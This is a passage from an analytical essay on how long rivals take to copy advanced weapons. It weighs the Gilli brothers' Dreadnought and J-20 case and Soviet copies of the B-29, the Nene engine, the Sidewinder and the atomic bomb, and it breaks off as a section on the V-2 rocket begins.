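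Germany looked poorly placed to respond. It had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of serious experience in building its own. Kaiser Wilhelm II kept interfering with designs, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, opposed bigger ships because their cost threatened the political coalition that paid for his fleet. Tirpitz also held back research on turbines. German yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept designing older types until late 1905.

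Even so, Gilli and Gilli judge that Germany caught up within three to five years. By 1910 or 1911, German firms without foreign partners were making good turbines. Krupp, the German steelmaker, produced six-inch armour about as effective as eight inches of British-made Harvey plate. The German navy bought one of the best British instruments for aiming guns at long range, tested it against a German design and found little difference. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British gunners hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and German gunners with 2.3 per cent.

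China had many more advantages than Germany when it started its stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its economy was growing much faster, and its defence spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Besides the files its hackers took, it had the wreckage of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, Israeli help with radar and fire control, access to American F-16s through Pakistan, and a Russian licence to produce the Su-27 fighter. Western aerospace firms had also set up joint ventures in the country. If espionage and globalisation make copying easy, China should have had little trouble copying a stealth fighter.

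The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the programme began. The brothers thought it still fell well short of the F-22. Its canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, enlarge its radar echo from the front, and it was easier to detect from the sides and rear. China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 the engine meant for the J-20 exploded during a ground test. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed had Russian engines.

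China took longer than Germany to match the leader, but the two figures have different starting points. Germany's "three to five years" runs from the day Britain fielded its ship, while China's "about twenty" runs from the start of its own programme, several years before the F-22 entered service in 2005. Measuring both from the leader's fielding date makes the difference between them smaller.

| | Dreadnought and Germany | F-22 and China |
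|---|---|---|
| Leader fields the weapon | 1906 | 2005 |
| Rival fields its first counterpart | 1909 (*Nassau*) | 2017 (J-20) |
| Lead on that count | 3 years | 12 years |
| Rival fields one with comparable engines | 1912 (*Kaiser*) | 2026 at the earliest |
| Lead on that count | 6 years | 21 years or more |

Germany's first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, still had piston engines, and the country's first turbine battleship followed in 1912. The Chinese delay is about four times the German one whichever ship is used, so the brothers' finding still holds after the correction.

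Their evidence on espionage is weaker. The fifty terabytes they cite as taken by Chinese hackers included much besides fighter data. The hackers' first reported intrusions were in 2007, when Chengdu had been working on the J-20 for most of a decade, and the aircraft flew in January 2011. Stolen files could have improved the J-20, but they came too late to determine its basic layout. The J-20 is therefore less useful than the brothers suggest for judging how far a full set of plans would take a rival.

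The F-22 also took about twenty years from start to service, and the brothers conclude that China saved almost no time. But Lockheed had already built the F-117, while China had little experience of producing combat aircraft beyond Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Without help, China might have needed thirty years, so matching Lockheed's pace may have saved it about ten. The brothers put the cost of the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and that of the F-22 at about $143 million. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but their own figures work out at 16 to 30 per cent.

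### Copying your own work

The brothers' best supporting evidence is the United States' struggle to remake a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it uses in some nuclear warheads. The country made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. When it needed more to refurbish the warheads, it failed repeatedly, because it had kept few records of the process and nearly all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Success took about ten years and more than $90 million. Los Alamos National Laboratory later traced part of the trouble to the raw material. Modern cleaning removed an impurity that the old process had depended on. The people making Fogbank in the 1980s did not know this, so no spy could have stolen it from them.

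The other case is the F-22. The Pentagon had planned its fleet for a war against large numbers of advanced Soviet aircraft, and it kept cutting the order after the Cold War ended. In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, announced that production would stop at 187, according to NDU Press (2019). The line closed in 2011. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost about $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of the 194 aircraft it had in mind. Gilli and Gilli treat this as the hardest test of their argument, because the country copying the aircraft had invented it and still had all the drawings.

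The restart estimate is weaker evidence than Fogbank because it measures money rather than time. It also includes ordinary costs that have little to do with lost skill, such as reopening suppliers' lines and replacing electronics that nobody makes any more. Still, both cases show that T_build is well above zero even for a country that has every document, so a thief with the same documents should expect to wait longer.

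### Objections and replies

Political scientists objected that a country that wants a weapon badly enough will get it. Mauro Gilli told Gady that this misunderstands the problem, because some skills take years of practice, however much a government wants them. He and his brother found that engineers and defence managers mostly agreed with them. He said China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s, and its engineers still could not explain why their best ones blew up.

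Robert Farley, who teaches and writes about military affairs, thought the argument important. In The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019), he wrote that if the brothers were right, the first mover's advantage might be growing. In a later column there, he raised several doubts. He called Dreadnought an "architectural" innovation, meaning a new arrangement of existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of the all-big-gun ship before Britain but built theirs more slowly. If Dreadnought was easy to copy because it was architectural, then comparing it with the F-22 is weak evidence that copying became harder between 1906 and 2005. He suggested guided munitions as a better modern equivalent, and noted that China seemed to have mastered those better than stealth.

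The brothers replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that Dreadnought was the most complex weapon of its day and that several of its technologies were new. Turbines had reached warships only in the late 1890s, and the Royal Navy did not choose its modern fire-control system until 1913. They added that by Farley's standard the F-22 might also be architectural, because its stealth improved on the F-117's, reducing the radar echo from that of a golf ball to that of a metal marble, and its engine descended from those of the F-15 and F-16. This is a fair answer on classification, but the comparison remains difficult because the two cases are a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity. Germany, for instance, was already a world leader in steel and chemicals, so it may already have had the skills the battleship demanded.

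Farley also observed that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. In a second article for The Diplomat, the brothers replied that second place may be worth little in a contest between radar and aircraft, because a couple of badly tightened fasteners can reveal an aircraft to radar. They found it more remarkable that stealth had spread so slowly. The physics had been in print since 1962, American professors had published technical insights since the 1980s, and Russia and China had both examined the F-117 wreck. Yet in 2019 no other country had a bomber like the B-2 or a fighter like the F-22.

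His point about law is harder to answer, because the brothers did not discuss export controls, patents and treaties, which also keep weapons from spreading. The United States and the European Community stopped arms sales to China in 1989, so Chengdu could not buy Western engines or hire their makers as openly as a German shipyard could in 1907. Some of the delay that the brothers attribute to complexity therefore resulted from these restrictions, though nobody has worked out how much.

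Farley suspected that legitimate arms sales spread technology better than hacking does. China's copying of the Su-27 partly supports him. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the aircraft and make key materials for it. In 2004 China broke the agreement so that it could build its own version, and at one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, against 400 for the Su-27's. The brothers treat this as proof of how hard copying is, and in 2019 it looked that way. But Shenyang persisted, and by 2025 it was building about a hundred a year of the J-16, an advanced fighter of the same family.

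*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), published in International Security, contains a letter by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh and the brothers' response. Horowitz, one of the scholars the article had criticised, had written that copying a specific technology is not difficult and had warned that military technology could become "lootable". His later work gives another reason why weapons spread slowly. *To compete or strategically retreat?* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) studies the combination of sensors and precision weapons that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War, which other countries adopted more slowly than many theorists would have expected. Horowitz and Schwartz explain this through the threats that states face, and they reject the assumption that a more capable adversary always makes a state build more. On this account, a country may lack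 a weapon because its government chose not to compete. That could explain why few countries have stealth fighters, but not why China was slow to build one, since it was trying hard.

### The J-20 since 2019

The brothers wrote when China had few J-20s and was still searching for a reliable engine. Justin Bronk's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published by the London defence institute RUSI in January 2026, reports that the fleet has since grown and improved. In 2020 China had about 50 J-20s, which Bronk calls relatively immature, and was building about 20 a year. By mid-2025 about 300 had entered service, and by late 2025 the factory was reportedly producing about 120 a year of the improved J-20A and its two-seat counterpart. Bronk expects about 1,000 in service by 2030, roughly what that rate would produce, whereas the United States stopped at 187 F-22s.

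These are estimates from open sources, since China publishes no totals. Bronk checked them against interviews with Western and Asian air forces that he could not quote, so they are probably not far wrong. He was less alarmed in an earlier article, *Chinese and Russian Stealth Fighters Close the Gap*, which called fears about the two countries' stealth fighters overstated "for now".

A large fleet can still consist of inferior aircraft, and in 2019 the engine was the J-20's clearest weakness. The J-20 used Russian engines and then the Chinese WS-10C while Chengdu waited for the WS-15, the engine it had wanted from the start. According to Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relays Military Watch Magazine, a J-20 flew with one WS-15 in January 2022 and with two in June 2023, and the first production aircraft with the new engines flew on 27 December 2025.

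| Engine | Aircraft | Maximum thrust per engine (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| WS-10C | J-20 | 31,000 to 32,000 |
| F119 | F-22 | 35,000 |
| WS-15 | J-20A | 40,000 to 42,000 |
| F135 | F-35 | 43,000 |

The figures for the Chinese engines and the F119, rounded and converted to pounds, come from a Russian report, VPK.name's *Полноценное пятое поколение*, and a Vietnamese one, VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ*. The extra thrust matters mainly for flying faster than sound without the afterburner, which burns fuel in the exhaust and makes the aircraft easy to spot by its heat. According to VPK.name, a J-20 with WS-10C engines has to accelerate with the afterburner, coast, and accelerate again. With the WS-15 it can supposedly cruise at one and a half times the speed of sound or more, as the F-22 does.

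Photographs show new aircraft in yellow primer with exhaust nozzles of the shape associated with the WS-15, but they do not show the engine's thrust or how long it lasts. China's Su-27 engines had also reached production aircraft while they still needed an overhaul every 30 hours. An aircraft that first flew in the last week of 2025 cannot have joined a squadron before 2026, so J-20s with F-22-class engines have only just begun to enter service, if they have at all.

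The cause of the engine's delay closely fits the brothers' argument. Trud reported that the main challenge late in the programme was keeping up quality when mass-producing the single-crystal turbine blades and the discs that hold them, which is a factory skill. China had the F-35's engine schematics by 2011, but it took about fourteen more years to put an engine of that class into production aircraft.

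Outsiders can learn a lot about the J-20's shape and engine but little about its computing and mission systems, according to a study published by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Sornsin (2025) introduces the study in *A Look at China's J-20 AESA Radar*, and National Security Journal makes the same point. Nobody has published reliable evidence on how well the J-20's software merges its sensor readings, which may matter more in combat than speed.

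Gilli and Gilli filled this gap with an inference. Since China could not copy American airframes or engines, they wrote, there was little reason to think that it had managed sensors and software, which are harder. This now looks like their weakest step. A country can master a harder technology without first mastering an easier one, and China is stronger in electronics than in metallurgy. RUSI reports that every fighter China still produces has a modern radar with an electronically steered beam. Bronk also rates the sensors of Chinese air defence systems well above Russia's, which he attributes to China's better-funded electronics and software industry. That runs against Gilli and Gilli's claim that civilian industry no longer helps much with weapons, though it doesn't settle how good the J-20's software is.

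China's missiles bear out Farley's suggestion that it would master simpler systems sooner, since a missile has far fewer parts than a fighter. Bronk writes that two Chinese air-to-air missiles already in service, the PL-15 and PL-17, have a longer range than their American and European counterparts. In May 2025 Pakistani pilots flying Chinese J-10C fighters used the export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one Indian Rafale, a modern French fighter. The shootdown shows that a country can lead in one class of weapon while lagging in another.

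### A long delay that ended

Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), an opinion piece, was still sceptical, comparing the United States to the sprinter Usain Bolt and China to a child preparing for a first school race. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the 300 J-20s China already had in June 2025, though the J-20 may still be easier to detect than the F-22 because it has kept its canards.

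The evidence since 2019 supports the brothers' explanation of the delay. China had money, foreign partners, stolen files and a strong wish to succeed, yet it fielded its first version twelve years after the F-22 and took about twenty years to build one with engines in the same class. Germany had taken three and six years for the equivalent steps after Dreadnought. Their explanation would have been refuted if China had fielded a full equal by 2010, but China did not come close. The brothers never claimed that China was bound to fail, and Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up with time.

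Their forecast did worse. In the same interview he said that globalisation and similar changes would not deprive the American defence industry of its advantage any time soon. Within seven years, RUSI judged that the West could no longer count on air superiority over the western Pacific. The argument doesn't specify how long a lead should last, so it would have fitted ten years or forty equally well. The United States also helped China by closing the F-22 production line in 2011, and the J-20A is now catching up with that fighter, which entered service in 2005.

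The engine is the most instructive evidence about secrecy. China still had to do the work despite having stolen schematics, so protecting them would probably have given the United States little extra time. The lead came from the difficulty of making the engine, perhaps with help from the embargo.

That protection does not start afresh with each new aircraft. Chinese factories now have the skills that China took decades to learn, and by the brothers' own reasoning those skills should make the next aircraft quicker to build. Bronk expects the J-35 to draw on the J-20's electronics and weapons. In 2025 China also flew at least two prototypes of a later generation of stealth fighter, and he thinks these aircraft will probably reach service faster than their Western equivalents.

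## Soviet copies of the B-29, the Nene engine, the atomic bomb and the Sidewinder

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying has become harder. Consistent with that, the Soviet Union of the 1940s and 1950s copied Western weapons faster than China copied the stealth fighter. Between 1944 and 1960, Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber, the British Nene jet engine, the American Sidewinder missile and the American atomic bomb, each within about five years of getting the design. They had an example or detailed documents before they started building, so most of the remaining Western lead was building time (T_build).

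### An American bomber in millimetres

The Boeing B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the project that built the atomic bomb. The crew flew in pressurised cabins and fired the guns by remote control, with analogue computers correcting the aim. B-29s first went into combat on 5 June 1944. The Soviet Union had asked the United States for 120 of them and received none.

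Less than eight weeks later, on 29 July, the Soviet Union got a B-29 anyway when one damaged in a raid on Manchuria landed at Vladivostok. Three more came down in the area soon afterwards, one in a crash. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, as a neutral country should, and later let them escape through Iran, but it kept the aircraft.

Walter Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, describes how the Soviet Union copied the B-29 in *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009). In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane within two years. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. His engineers dismantled one B-29, kept a second on the ground for reference and flew a third to train test crews. They weighed, measured and photographed every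 piece and identified its material. About 900 factories and institutes took part and produced 105,000 drawings.

Stalin wanted an exact copy, because a change to one part would force changes to its neighbours. This was impossible because American mills rolled aluminium sheet to fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it to millimetres and could not switch. For example, if a B-29 panel was a sixteenth of an inch (1.59 millimetres) thick and the nearest Soviet sheets were 1.5 and 2 millimetres, the thinner sheet might be too weak and the thicker one would make the panel 26 per cent heavier. Always choosing the thicker sheet would have made the bomber too heavy to fly far. Tupolev's engineers therefore had to work out how much strength each part needed, choose a thickness for it, and then adjust whatever joined it. They kept the aircraft within 1 per cent of its planned weight. This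 required engineers who could already design a large aircraft.

The Soviets did not copy everything. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, the engines were a Soviet design whose cylinders resembled those of an American engine that Soviet factories had built under licence. That licence had given the country an engine industry that could match the B-29's engine without taking it apart. The copy, the Tu-4, also carried Soviet cannon instead of American machine guns. Otherwise Tupolev refused suppliers who lobbied for their own products. He had been arrested in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to the Germans, and he knew that Lavrenti Beria, head of the secret police, might treat a harmless improvement as treason.

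The Tu-4 first flew on 19 May 1947. When three of them flew over Moscow on 3 August, Western observers hoped they were the interned B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared. It was a passenger version that the Americans had never built. Trials went on into 1949, and by 1950 more than 270 Tu-4s were in service.

Boyne thinks the lasting benefit went to Soviet industry. The hardest parts to copy were in fields where the country was weak, such as plastics, radar, lubricants and above all the gun-aiming computers. Hundreds of suppliers had to match an American sample instead of working in their usual way, and thousands of workers learned new skills. The Soviet space programme later adopted Tupolev's way of organising the work. Boyne claims that the copy brought all of these industries into the modern age. This is plausible but hard to check, because he does not say how they would have developed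 without the B-29. In the model's terms, the copy built absorptive capacity for later projects.

The Tu-4 was already ageing. It could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight, and jet fighters were soon shooting down B-29s, which had the same design, over Korea. By 1949 the Soviet Union had caught up with the American bombers of 1944, but the United States was already replacing the B-29.

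### An engine for sale

The Soviet fighters that made the B-29 obsolete used a copied British engine. Rolls-Royce first ran the engine, the Nene, in 1944 and by 1946 was offering it and the smaller Derwent to foreign buyers. Soviet jets at the time used copies of German engines and could stay in the air only briefly. In the spring of 1946 Moscow ordered 20 of the British engines and asked to buy the manufacturing rights.

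The British government refused the manufacturing rights, which it classified as secret, and for some months it refused the engines too. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Britain was deep in debt and needed Soviet timber, and Moscow hinted that a refusal would put the timber at risk. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" But the Air Ministry said that Rolls-Royce was confident of staying several steps ahead of any customer. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, approved the sale of the engines.

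The Air Ministry's reasoning is sound when the seller keeps putting better versions into service, but Britain was slow to do so. No British squadron flew a Nene-powered fighter until the Royal Navy received one in 1951. By then, Soviet pilots had been flying with the copy for about two years.

According to Hansard (1948), the official record of the British Parliament, the government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell 10 Nenes in September 1946 and 15 more the following March. With 30 Derwents, the total was 55 engines, none of them on the secret list. Two weeks after the minister gave these figures, a junior colleague told the House that refusing a licence would have gone against the general export policy of the time (Hansard, 1948).

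Before any engine arrived, Artem Mikoyan, who designed the MiG fighters, visited British factories with the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist. The Polish aviation enthusiast Placha Hetman (2020) writes in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* that they singled out the metal in the turbine in their report to the Soviet leadership. In February 1947 the Soviet government secretly decided to copy both engines.

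A turbine blade sits in hot gas while the spinning wheel pulls it outwards. Hot metal under a steady pull slowly stretches, which engineers call creep, and a blade that stretches far enough will hit the casing around it. British metallurgists had developed a nickel-chromium alloy, Nimonic 80, that resisted creep unusually well. A Soviet chemist could identify the ingredients of a British blade, but the furnace settings used to make it were as hard to work out as those for the F-35's blades would be.

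The Soviet substitute stretched much faster. Placha Hetman's figures are for the RD-500, a copy of the Derwent, but he writes that the RD-45, a copy of the Nene, had the same problems at first. Inspectors rejected more than 30 per cent of the blade castings. The engines seldom lasted the promised 100 hours between overhauls, gave 11 per cent less thrust than the original and burned about a third more fuel for each unit of thrust. The engineers caused some of the trouble by simplifying the fuel system and replacing ten combustion chambers with nine larger ones, which cracked. Building one engine took 20,000 hours of labour in 1947 and 4,700 by March 1949.

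Even a mediocre copy of the Nene was far better than any other jet engine the Soviet Union had. The MiG-15 fighter first flew at the end of 1947 and reached squadrons by October 1949. Klimov then enlarged the engine's turbine and combustion chambers and increased the airflow. The result, the VK-1, had 19 per cent more thrust than the original Nene and powered the later MiG-15s. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a closed Senate hearing that the Soviet version was better than any American jet engine. He had an incentive to praise Soviet weapons because Congress funded his own, but the MiG-15 did outfly most of the American aircraft it met in Korea.

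British politicians argued for years about how much of Britain's lead the sale had given away. In a debate in June 1953, the junior minister A. R. W. Low said that Britain had been about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in jet engines in 1946, and three years or less ahead by 1949 (Hansard, 1953). By his figures, the sale had shortened the lead by about two years. Low was a Conservative attacking the previous Labour government, and he did not explain where the five-year figure came from. George Wigg, the Labour member who had called and opened the debate, said the engineers he had consulted all agreed that the real secret was the "know-how", which nobody could get from an engine. The record of the RD-500 supports Wigg about the metal. But Low's argument was stronger overall, since the Soviets did produce an almost exact copy. Wigg also suggested that they might have made something good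 from captured German prototypes without the Nene, but this was a guess.

The Americans were furious about the sale and tried to prevent another. When Britain wanted to export the Comet, the first jet airliner, with a newer engine called the Avon, Washington objected that communist agents would get at the engine. British officials drew up safeguards that allowed only British technicians, on British territory, to carry out scheduled maintenance for the first 18 months. Then, on 1 May 1954, Soviet jet bombers flew over Red Square with engines that were of the same general type as the Avon but looked more powerful. This suggests that keeping the Avon from the Soviets would have gained very little. *The Comet Affair* goes further and concludes that the Soviets had not needed Western engines, but by 1954 Soviet factories had built thousands of copies of the Nene and had probably learned a good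 deal about turbines from them.

### The missile that did not explode

The Sidewinder, an American missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, entered service with the US Navy in 1956. Its designers had kept it small and cheap. In September 1958 the United States supplied some to Taiwan, whose pilots fired them at Chinese MiG-17 fighters over the Taiwan Strait. By the usual account, one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding, and the pilot flew back to base with it.

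China was then a Soviet ally and eventually passed the missile on, though the alliance was already deteriorating. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in his memoirs that the Chinese took a long time to hand it over and that part of the heat sensor was missing when it arrived. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, less than two years after the fight over the strait, and MiG-21s were soon carrying it.

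The Sidewinder was the quickest of these weapons and engines to copy, partly because the Soviet Union already had its own guided air-to-air missile in service, which steered along a radar beam, and so had the factories and test ranges. The Sidewinder also had few parts, and much of its originality was in their arrangement, which anyone could see by opening the casing. Each tail fin, for example, carried a small notched wheel. The passing air spun the wheels, and their spin kept the missile from rolling, which otherwise required a separate control system. An engineer new to the idea could understand it in an afternoon, and an ordinary machine shop could make the part. The Nene was harder to copy because the difficulty was in the metal itself, which engineers could not work out by taking the engine apart.

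The heat sensor was harder to copy because it needed a specially prepared material. Early K-13s inherited the weaknesses of early Sidewinders, which could lose a target against the sun or in a tight turn. Gennady Sokolovsky, who later became chief engineer at the Soviet missile bureau, compared the captured weapon to a university course in building missiles. Boyne claims the same benefit for the B-29, but Sokolovsky was an engineer in the organisation that did the copying.

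### The atomic spies

The Soviet Union had thousands of pages of documents on the atomic bomb but no example to take apart. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American design on 29 August 1949.

In October 1941 a British spy in London passed Moscow its first important document, a secret report in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected that the information was a trap, the Stanford historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. That autumn Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead it, read the report and recognised it as the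 work of very good physicists. The report had not fully leaked until the Soviets believed it, so its T_leak was closer to a year than to zero.

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and went to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, with a British team. Ted Hall, an American physicist, volunteered to the Soviets in 1944, when he was 19. David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied a part. Oscar Seborer was unknown for 70 years, until the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a survey of the historical literature, estimates that spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's staff and took about 10,000 pages. Most acted from political conviction.

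Fuchs and Hall each supplied the bomb's design without knowing about the other, so their agreement was important evidence that it was genuine. Beria still feared a deception, and his scientists had reason to think they would be shot if the first test failed.

American security around the atomic bomb was strict, but it was aimed mainly at people other than the Soviets. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that it kept the project secret from the Axis powers and from Congress, which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, feared would cut his budget. It failed against the Soviet Union, then an ally. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and disliked each other. Many of the best physicists were also sympathetic to the Soviet Union, so a strict loyalty test would have deprived the project of talent it needed.

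The Soviets had to keep the stolen material secret from their own side as well. Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions in seminars (Holloway, Carnegie Corporation, 1995). The physicists then did the research themselves. Many assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

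### The Smyth Report

The other major source was public. On 11 August 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and they expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted a single approved text so that tens of thousands of former employees would know what they could talk about.

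Groves, who cared more about secrecy than almost anyone, supported publication because he thought the technical details mattered most, and the report left them out. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time than the details would. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, judges the critics "more right than wrong". The report showed the scale of the effort and which methods had been worth pursuing, and readers could guess from its omissions which had failed. Soviet managers used it as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work. Fuchs's papers could not have been used this way, because hardly anyone was allowed to read them.

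In the model, T_leak for the outline was a matter of days, and the leader caused the leak. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that the bomb worked.

### Uranium and reactors

The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic bomb project after Hiroshima. Early in 1945 the project employed perhaps a thousand people, and in May its leaders, who already had much of the stolen material, asked for about 400 more. On 20 August Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way.

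About half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where its uranium would come from. Groves had tried to buy or remove every supply he could find, and that December he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops took 1,000 tons of uranium oxide out of eastern Germany before the Red Army moved in. The policy worked until the Soviets searched properly and, in 1946, found large deposits in the mountains of their zone of Germany, where some 200,000 people were soon mining.

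A Soviet search party had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year, but by his estimate the oxide saved a sizeable fraction of the time that historians credit to all the spies together.

The Soviet Union had the drawings for about four years before its factories could produce the bomb. The reactor that was to make the plutonium broke down and stayed shut for a year, and the plant for enriching uranium, the alternative material, produced nothing usable until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that they would miss that date, and later that they would miss the next one.

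### How much time the spies saved

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives the best-known estimate of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project, which is two to three years. Without intelligence, he writes, the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. He doesn't put the saving higher because Soviet physicists were already strong, and two of them in Leningrad had worked out the essentials of a chain reaction by 1941. Their expertise also allowed the Soviets to understand what the spies sent.

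Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time. Because nobody in Moscow fully trusted the material, Soviet scientists checked all of it repeatedly, and he thinks it is an open question whether that took less work than starting from scratch. He does grant that the spies "saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but sides with him, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right as a general rule, but Gordin's point is stronger for the plants, which the Soviets still had to build and run after checking the stolen drawings.

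The record of the enrichment plant is also consistent with Holloway's date. He says in the museum interview that the Soviets would have preferred a simpler kind of bomb if they had had enriched uranium, and they had none before 1951. Without stolen plans, they could still have built the simpler bomb as their first weapon at about that time, even if their physicists had never solved the harder design.

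American forecasters expected the Soviet bomb to take longer. In 1946 they estimated that it would arrive between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953 and were almost certain that it could not come before 1951, according to a history published by the CIA. They could barely see the Soviet programme, so their dates are poor evidence of what the Soviets could have done alone. The test shocked Washington because it came earlier than expected, although it was two years behind the Soviet schedule.

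The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, allows a rough comparison of Soviet progress with and without help from spies. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of American ideas for it, which Beria's organisation showed to one team of physicists but not to another. Andrei Sakharov, in the team that never saw it, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. The United States had tested a larger and better type in November 1952. The Soviets tested their equivalent in November 1955, and Holloway believes that they found it independently, since its designers told the leadership beforehand that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea. The Soviet Union was therefore three years behind with little help from spies, after being four years behind on the atomic bomb with a great deal of help. By then it had the mines, reactors and experienced staff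 that it had lacked in 1945. This does not show that the earlier spying was useless, but the design was evidently not what held the Soviets back.

Even two or three years can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that without the spies the Korean War might have come later or not at all. But the bomb was only one of Stalin's reasons, since by then the communists had also won in China and American troops had left South Korea.

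### What the documents left out

MacKenzie and Spinardi use the early bomb programmes to argue that a country with the documents still has to recreate the skill, and so partly reinvent the bomb. The Soviet and British copies both took longer than the American original. If documents were enough, they should have been quicker, because the inventors had to explore dead ends. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and set out to reproduce the bomb developed there. The Independent reported that this took them almost six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, and that they had many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different design.

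The Soviet Union and Britain may have been slow to copy because they lacked money rather than skill. The war had ruined the western Soviet Union and nearly bankrupted Britain, and both had to build their industries from nothing, as the Americans had done with far more to spend. Kurchatov's secrecy makes the Soviet case even harder to interpret, because physicists who were not allowed to see the stolen papers had to rediscover their contents whether or not the papers were complete.

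The reactor is better evidence for the argument. The Soviets had stolen reports, Smyth's published account of American reactors and a leader who would commit any resources, but the reactor still failed for a year until its operators learned to run it. With both the reactor and the RD-500's blades, the missing knowledge was about how materials behave in use, and people learned it through failures.

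### The four delays

The comparison below dates the Nene from when Rolls-Royce put it on sale, because it had hardly entered service anywhere by 1946. For the bomb, it compares test dates. A Tu-4 did not drop a Soviet atomic bomb until October 1951, so the American lead in a usable weapon was nearer six years than four. Only the Sidewinder's lead owed much to the Soviets not having the design, since two of its four years passed before they obtained a missile.

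| | West had it | Soviets had the design | Soviet version | Lead | Time to copy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 (Tu-4) | June 1944 | July 1944 | 1949 | 5 years | 5 years, the first of them idle | Metric sheet, electronics |
| Nene (RD-45) | 1946 | 1947 | October 1949 | 3 years | 2½ years | Turbine alloy |
| Sidewinder (K-13) | 1956 | Late 1958 | 1960 | 4 years | Under 2 years | Heat sensor |
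| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Mid-1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4 years | Uranium, reactors |

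## The V-2 rocket in the Soviet Union and China

Soviet engineers copied the B-29 from sample aircraft without drawings, and the atomic bomb from documents without a sample. The German V-2 missile allows a closer comparison because three countries built on its design, each starting with a different mix of engineers, hardware and documents.

The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen for about a minute, then coasted to a target up to about 300 kilometres away. Gyroscopes detected any tilt and moved graphite vanes in the exhaust to correct it. The range depended on when the engine cut out. The rocket fell faster than sound, so no defence could stop it. Germany began firing V-2s in September 1944 and built about 6,000, but they were too inaccurate to do much military damage with a one-ton conventional warhead. But the engine impressed foreign engineers. Its 25 tons of thrust was more than fifteen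 times that of the largest liquid-fuelled rocket the Soviet Union had made.

### Dividing the spoils

American troops reached the main V-2 factory first. Concentration camp prisoners had assembled the missiles there, in tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. The Americans held the area until they handed it over to the Red Army in the summer of 1945. Before leaving, they removed about 100 missiles, mostly in parts, and 14 tons of documents that the designers had hidden in a tunnel in the Harz mountains. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development work, surrendered to them along with some 500 colleagues.

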